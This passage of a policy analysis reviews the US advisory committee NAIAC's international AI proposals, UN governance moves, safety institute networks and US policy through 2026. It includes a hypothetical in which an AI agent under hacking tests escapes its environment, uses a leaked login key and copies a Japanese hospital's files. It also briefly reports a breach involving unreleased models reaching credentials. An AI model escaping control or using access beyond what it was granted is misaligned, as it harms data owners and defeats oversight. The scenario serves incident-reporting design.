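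It is less clear how much the new participants gained. Research ICT Africa credited the summit with treating AI as a route to development as well as a source of risk, but asked what the signatures meant for governance led by the Global South. The Global Network Initiative found that these summits often resemble trade shows and that groups outside government and industry still have limited influence over agendas and outcomes.

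### The capacity network and the UN report

By January 2025 NAIAC wanted to offer poorer countries more than participation in summits. It proposed a Global AI Capacity Development Network, which would link centres in different countries to share expertise, resources and policies, particularly with regions that have little access to AI. It suggested that the United States propose the network at the Paris summit. This was hardly realistic, since the committee voted on the draft only two weeks before the summit, and there is no sign that American officials raised the idea there.

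Here the committee relied on the UN report, and it did the same for two of its older proposals:

| NAIAC's proposal | UN recommendation it cited | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Spread the AI RMF abroad | An AI standards exchange | The exchange would register and compare many standards, while NAIAC was promoting one framework |
| MAIRI | An international scientific panel on AI | The panel would review existing research in yearly reports, while MAIRI would do research |
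| Global AI Capacity Development Network | A capacity development network | The UN's centres would be affiliated with the UN, while NAIAC named no parent body |

NAIAC accurately called the scientific panel "complementary" to MAIRI. The third match, on a network of centres, is the closest, but the UN version is much more concrete. The UN AI Advisory Body wanted the centres to train public officials, offer fellowships, and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to computing power and training data. NAIAC described this as a recommendation to "create and fund" a network, but the money would come largely from a global fund for AI, which was a separate recommendation. NAIAC did not take up that recommendation, so its own network had no obvious way to pay for computers.

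The UN body noted that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. It thought that even a funded network could not realistically promise access to computing that rich countries struggle to get, and argued instead for a minimum level of support.

### Selling AI abroad

The Trump administration chose to promote AI exports rather than build a capacity network. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program. Through it, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The government supports the selected packages with diplomacy and finance.

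The case for exports rests partly on competition with China. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) warned that cheaper Chinese systems that are "good enough" could become the default in much of the world. It noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets within weeks of its release. Exports also have an advantage that NAIAC's network lacked, because paying customers give companies a reason to keep the service running.

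Even people who like the idea of the programme have doubts about it. In CSIS's *Experts React*, a collection of comments on the administration's plans, one contributor called the packages innovative but thought the financing too small and the necessary skills too scattered across agencies. The Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* points to "swing states" such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, which have good reasons to hedge between Washington and Beijing. It also recommends counting cloud services run by American companies as exports. That would get AI to customers quickly, but a government worried about dependence might be uneasy about renting foreign-controlled computers.

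A health ministry in Nigeria that wanted software to read chest X-rays could get a working product sooner through the export programme, if it had the money. A capacity network would instead help it train people to test the software on Nigerian patients, negotiate the contract or adapt an open model. The ministry would need some of those skills even if it bought the software. The UN body likewise wrote that countries need a basic understanding of AI whether they buy, borrow or build it. The two approaches would therefore work better together. Exports alone will tend not to reach the countries least able to pay.

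### The UN dialogue and the American position

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly carried out parts of the UN advisory body's plan by creating the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) dates the first session to July 2026, alongside the UN's AI for Good summit, and the second to May 2027. The advisory body had wanted two meetings a year. The NYU paper warns that the first session could turn into two days of scripted national statements, and recommends regional consultations and written submissions to bring in more views.

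The United States opposed giving the UN this role well before the first session. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the country rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the members of the scientific panel, which NAIAC had described as a complement to MAIRI.

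The administration is right that a forum of more than 190 governments is slow, includes states that use AI for censorship and surveillance, and could produce rules that burden American companies. But the dialogue cannot bind anyone, so the risk of central control is small at present. It is also one of the few places where the 118 countries outside the other initiatives can discuss AI rules with everyone else. Many of them are potential customers for American AI, and if Washington continues to take little part, China will find it easier to present itself as their partner.

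## International AI safety: how the committee defined it and what it asked for

NAIAC wrote most of its safety advice between October 2023 and May 2024, and little of it concerns other countries. Its definition of AI safety still matters for diplomacy, because governments that want to cooperate on safety have to agree on which systems and harms the term covers.

### A broad definition

On 5 March 2024, the committee heard from fifteen experts on two panels, including computer scientists, a former national cyber director and staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and civil society groups. NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024), which followed in May, treats safety as a property of a whole system in use, including the model, the people who operate it and the organisations around them.

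On this view, an AI system can be unsafe in two ways. It can make a technical error, such as when a self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian with darker skin. It can also work as designed and still do harm, such as when a criminal uses a language model to write phishing emails. Testing only the model will miss much of the second kind of problem. The committee compared this to the Quebec Bridge collapse of 1907 and the Chernobyl disaster, where organisational failures contributed as well as engineering ones.

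NAIAC's definition of AI safety covers both near-term and long-term risks, from discrimination to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. It applies to simple decision software as well as the most advanced models. NAIAC recommended that the US AI Safety Institute, the NIST unit launched in November 2023, develop evaluation standards for all of these. It also asked for substantial federal research funding. According to research it cited, 86% of evaluations of generative AI covered a system's capabilities rather than how people interact with it or how it affects society.

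Neither recommendation concerns other countries. The introduction mentions that some had launched safety institutes of their own, but that is only background.

### Breadth or a shared agenda

The Bletchley summit of November 2023 had started from a smaller group of systems than NAIAC did. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), a UK government background paper, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The UK government expected only a few companies to have the resources to build them. The paper also covered familiar risks such as disinformation, fraud and cyberattacks, so its scope was narrower than NAIAC's mainly in its choice of systems. NAIAC's definition of safety includes problems outside frontier AI, such as an old program that wrongly cuts off people's welfare payments.

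The argument for a broad agenda is that most countries will never build a frontier model, but will buy AI systems and use them in hospitals, banks and welfare offices. An agenda limited to frontier models gives these countries little to do except read other governments' test results. A broad agenda also makes more sense as AI agents spread, because the harm an agent can do depends heavily on the tools and permissions its users give it.

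A narrow agenda is more practical because several governments can run the same test on the same model and compare results without first agreeing on what counts as discrimination, which their laws define differently. Safety institutes are also small, and they can't use NAIAC's definition to decide what to test first because it doesn't rank the risks it lists. A few tests of advanced models are probably the better starting point for international work, while national regulators are better placed to deal with the welfare program.

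### The evidence for catastrophic risk

The May 2024 paper calls the evidence for AI's potentially catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative". NAIAC cited two of its fifteen speakers in support, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. This judgement was defensible at the time but is now out of date, most clearly for cyberattacks.

In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises this report and a meeting of policy experts held later that month. Participants said the major scientific reports now describe real-world harms, including cyberattacks. One participant pointed to a recent breach at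 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in which OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models had got into internal datasets and credentials.

Early on, Bengio (2023) warned the committee in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* that, by his estimate, misuse of AI would directly threaten national security and the democratic process within one to three years. His security forecast has held up fairly well. For biological weapons and loss of human control, the evidence is firmer than speculation, but it still comes more from tests than from actual disasters.

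### The papers of 2023

NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (October 2023) is a two-sentence statement that arguments about existential risk should not detract from "the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or from AI's opportunities. The committee took no position on whether AI could threaten human survival, and did not mention other countries. The statement assumes that existential and existing risks compete for attention. They do compete for money and officials' time, but some work, such as tracking incidents, helps with both.

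NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), published the same month, reports on an August hearing. It covers threats to elections, AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks, and systems that act in ways their developers do not understand, while noting that experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Two of the suggested remedies are international: joint research between institutes in different countries, and coordination with nations "beyond the traditional U.S. allies", for which the committee cited Senate testimony by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

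That second idea would extend cooperation beyond the "strategic allies" in NAIAC's legal mandate, possibly even to China. But the committee was reporting experts' suggestions, and NIST files both October papers as non-decisional. NAIAC's later safety papers do not propose working with rivals.

In December, NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) recommended that the new institute lead its own core research rather than leave it to the companies and universities that had volunteered for its consortium. One of the nine areas of work it suggested was ensuring "a suitable venue for international consensus building" on matters covered by President Biden's executive order and by earlier commitments such as the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. NAIAC did not say whether the institute should host this venue or which countries should attend.

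### More money for the institute

The committee noted that Britain had announced an initial £100 million for its safety institute, to show how far behind the United States was. Congress then provided $10 million to set up the American institute, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. In January 2025, the committee still put the institute's budget at about $10 million and asked for a significant increase, without naming a sum, so that the institute could hire highly skilled staff and work with its foreign counterparts on safety practices.

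The January draft compares the budget with about $290 billion of venture capital invested in AI over five years. That comparison is of little use, because a testing institute does not have to grow in proportion to the industry it tests. The British institute is a better comparison because it did similar work. The American institute had less than a tenth as much money, although the British figure may have covered several years.

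The best reason for the United States to pay for its own tests when Britain is already running them is that some tests require knowledge the US government will not share, especially about nuclear and biological weapons. In November 2024, the US institute set up a taskforce with the Defense and Energy Departments, the National Security Agency and others to test models for these risks. Partners could benefit from the conclusions without seeing the classified details.

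### AI Lead Response Teams

The January draft also proposes helping to create a global network of AI Lead Response Teams, which would report on and mitigate "AI risk incidents". The idea began as a single American team, which NAIAC proposed in *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023). The Commerce Department would lead the team, which would catalogue incidents, record vulnerabilities, test models and coordinate responses. Other departments would share the cost, and an existing federally funded research centre would run it.

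The committee's model was the computer emergency response team, or CERT, a group of specialists who collect reports of security flaws and help victims of attacks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the first one at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a program called the Morris worm had spread across the early internet. NAIAC mistakenly dated this to the mid-1980s. The committee liked the precedent because the Carnegie Mellon team had basic capabilities within several months.

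Only the last of the American team's six activities involved foreign partners, with whom the team was to work "as directed". Fifteen months later, NAIAC made working with foreign partners the main purpose of the proposal, but described it in a single sentence. That sentence named no members, host or budget, and did not define an incident.

The committee had also recommended reporting of "adverse events" in November 2023. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, who include the NAIAC member Daniel Ho, have since argued for such reporting because many risks depend on how people use a model and may only appear after its release, so pre-release tests can miss them. Healthcare and transport have long dealt with the same problem by collecting structured reports from manufacturers and users.

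### One incident in three countries

Suppose a company in California is testing an unreleased AI agent on hacking tasks. The agent gets out of its test environment, finds a login key someone left in public code, and copies files from a hosting service in France, including some that belong to a hospital in Japan.

The French service sees an ordinary break-in and calls its usual cybersecurity team. In 2023 NAIAC wanted its American team to handle only risks unique to AI and not duplicate the work of cybersecurity bodies. Under that rule, the stolen key would go to a cybersecurity team and the escape to an AI team, but nobody in France knows there was an escape. A useful definition of an incident would therefore have to include loss of control over an agent, even when the agent does no damage. If only serious harm counted, the company would not have to report an escape in which the agent copied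 nothing important, although other developers could learn just as much from it.

All three countries would also need to define an AI incident in roughly the same way. This is difficult even within the United States, where California and New York have had to coordinate their definitions, according to Tanner and colleagues. The technology think tank ITIF's *Pass the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) called on the AI Safety Institute to develop a common standard with other countries for reporting and naming vulnerabilities. With shared names, the teams in Paris and Tokyo could tell that they were dealing with the same flaw.

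Only the company has the logs that connect the break-in to its agent, so it needs a reason to come forward. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked whether a lab in this position would tell the world, notify the government confidentially or quietly fix the problem. They proposed a voluntary national reporting hub. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* favours compulsory reporting for certain incidents and voluntary reporting for others.

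Companies may fear lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes one expert who warned that reporting could invite litigation and another who thought it would reduce the risk, because a company that reports can show that it acted responsibly. Both could be right in this case, since a prompt report would make the company look diligent, but the Japanese hospital would also learn from it whom to sue. Lawmakers could bar the report itself as evidence in court but still let the hospital sue on other evidence.

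An American reporting duty would get the information only as far as Washington. The network would need a separate promise to pass it on, and rules about who receives what:

| Recipient | What it needs | When |
|---|---|---|
| French hosting service | The login key and the list of copied files | Immediately |
| Japanese hospital | Whether the files contained patient records | As soon as the French service knows |
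| Safety institutes and other developers | How the agent escaped | In confidence, before a public account |
| The public | What happened and what harm it did | Once the company has closed the gap |

Publishing the escape method too early would help attackers, and sharing it with a government that wants to use it for spying could do the same. Members would have to promise not to use it this way, and nobody could easily verify that they kept the promise. NAIAC's American team would have combined open, restricted and classified work. This mix makes sense for weapons risks, but foreign partners might worry that their reports would end up in the classified work and that they would get nothing back.

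No global network of this kind appears to exist. At their June 2026 summit in Évian, France, G7 leaders discussed sharing information about incidents. Two weeks earlier, Trump had ordered the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse through which companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse could handle part of the case above, but it partners with industry rather than foreign governments.

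### The International Network of AI Safety Institutes

Governments had more success with joint testing. The United States announced its safety institute at Bletchley, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 several countries issued a statement of intent to cooperate on safety science. That November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the first chair.

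According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), the network began with AI-generated content, testing large models, and risk assessments for advanced systems. Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on AI-generated content. The United States was to provide $3.8 million of this through USAID, which has since closed.

Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes also led a trial in which the network tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, false statements and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method can change the results. This is a good argument for the network, because a government cannot rely on another country's test without knowing the method.

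In January 2025, NAIAC listed the network's launch as background but did not propose what the network should do next. Its request for more money was the only part of the draft that would have directly helped the American institute do its share of the network's work.

### Paris and the change of name

Besides the capacity network for poorer countries, the committee wanted the administration to use the Paris summit in February 2025 to announce a list of AI priorities that would benefit all Americans and an ambitious project to address one of them. These were not safety proposals, but NAIAC hoped they would help the United States take a leading role internationally.

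Vice President JD Vance went to Paris with different priorities. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, and spoke of "AI opportunity" instead (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists four aims: making American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and making AI good for workers. The United States did not join the more than 60 countries that signed the summit's statement.

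Vance's main reason was that excessive regulation could cripple a fast-growing industry. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of Europe's risk-averse approach. Vance's concern is a serious argument against premature binding rules, but it hardly applies to the safety network, whose members share test methods and cannot regulate anyone.

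In June 2025, the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the reason: "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would sign voluntary testing agreements with companies and focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine rivals' AI systems for hidden malicious behaviour and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

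Carvao (2025) objected that the new name marked a turn away from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability, towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted a more favourable source, who expected the core mission to continue. The list of tasks supports that source on the testing of dangerous capabilities, which is close to the focus at Bletchley, but it omits the wider social questions in NAIAC's definition. NIST's renamed AI consortium still covers some of those questions, with task groups on "risks and impacts" and on the bias and limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

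### The network without "safety" in its name

The international network also dropped "safety" from its name. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* still lists the United States among its ten members.

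When the network's members met in Seoul in 2026, they had just completed their first best-practice guidance, meant for independent evaluators. According to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out what a model can do, and it builds on a NIST document. American methods are still spreading through the network, much as NAIAC had hoped, even though the United States no longer leads it. Singapore's institute also published advice on testing whole AI systems instead of just models, which brings the network closer to NAIAC's definition. Canada's institute wrote about how evaluators can be open about their methods while withholding details that would help attackers.

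### New Delhi and the order of June 2026

At the India summit in February 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI cannot lead to a brighter future if bureaucracies control its adoption, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). He encouraged other countries to build their own AI capacity on American technology. Tech Policy Press' *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on Domination* (2026) contrasted this approach with a growing consensus that AI policy should serve human rights and democratic governance.

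Even so, the United States endorsed the summit's declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) takes this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global institutions. Safety was no longer the main theme for the hosts either. According to TIME, the summit's official commitments on frontier AI did not overtly mention earlier summits' attempts at coordination.

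At home, the administration has since become more concerned about the most advanced models. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified process for identifying the models it covers. Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. The Treasury and two security agencies take the lead, and NIST is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether CAISI's tests would make use of the new access.

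Foreign governments have little part in this process, though its results affect them too. Because it is classified and run by security agencies, it is harder to share with the network than NIST's published methods. After the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, many partners in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to advanced American models. Security officials are likely to have a large say in what the United States tells its allies about dangerous models, because two security agencies share the lead with the Treasury under the June order.
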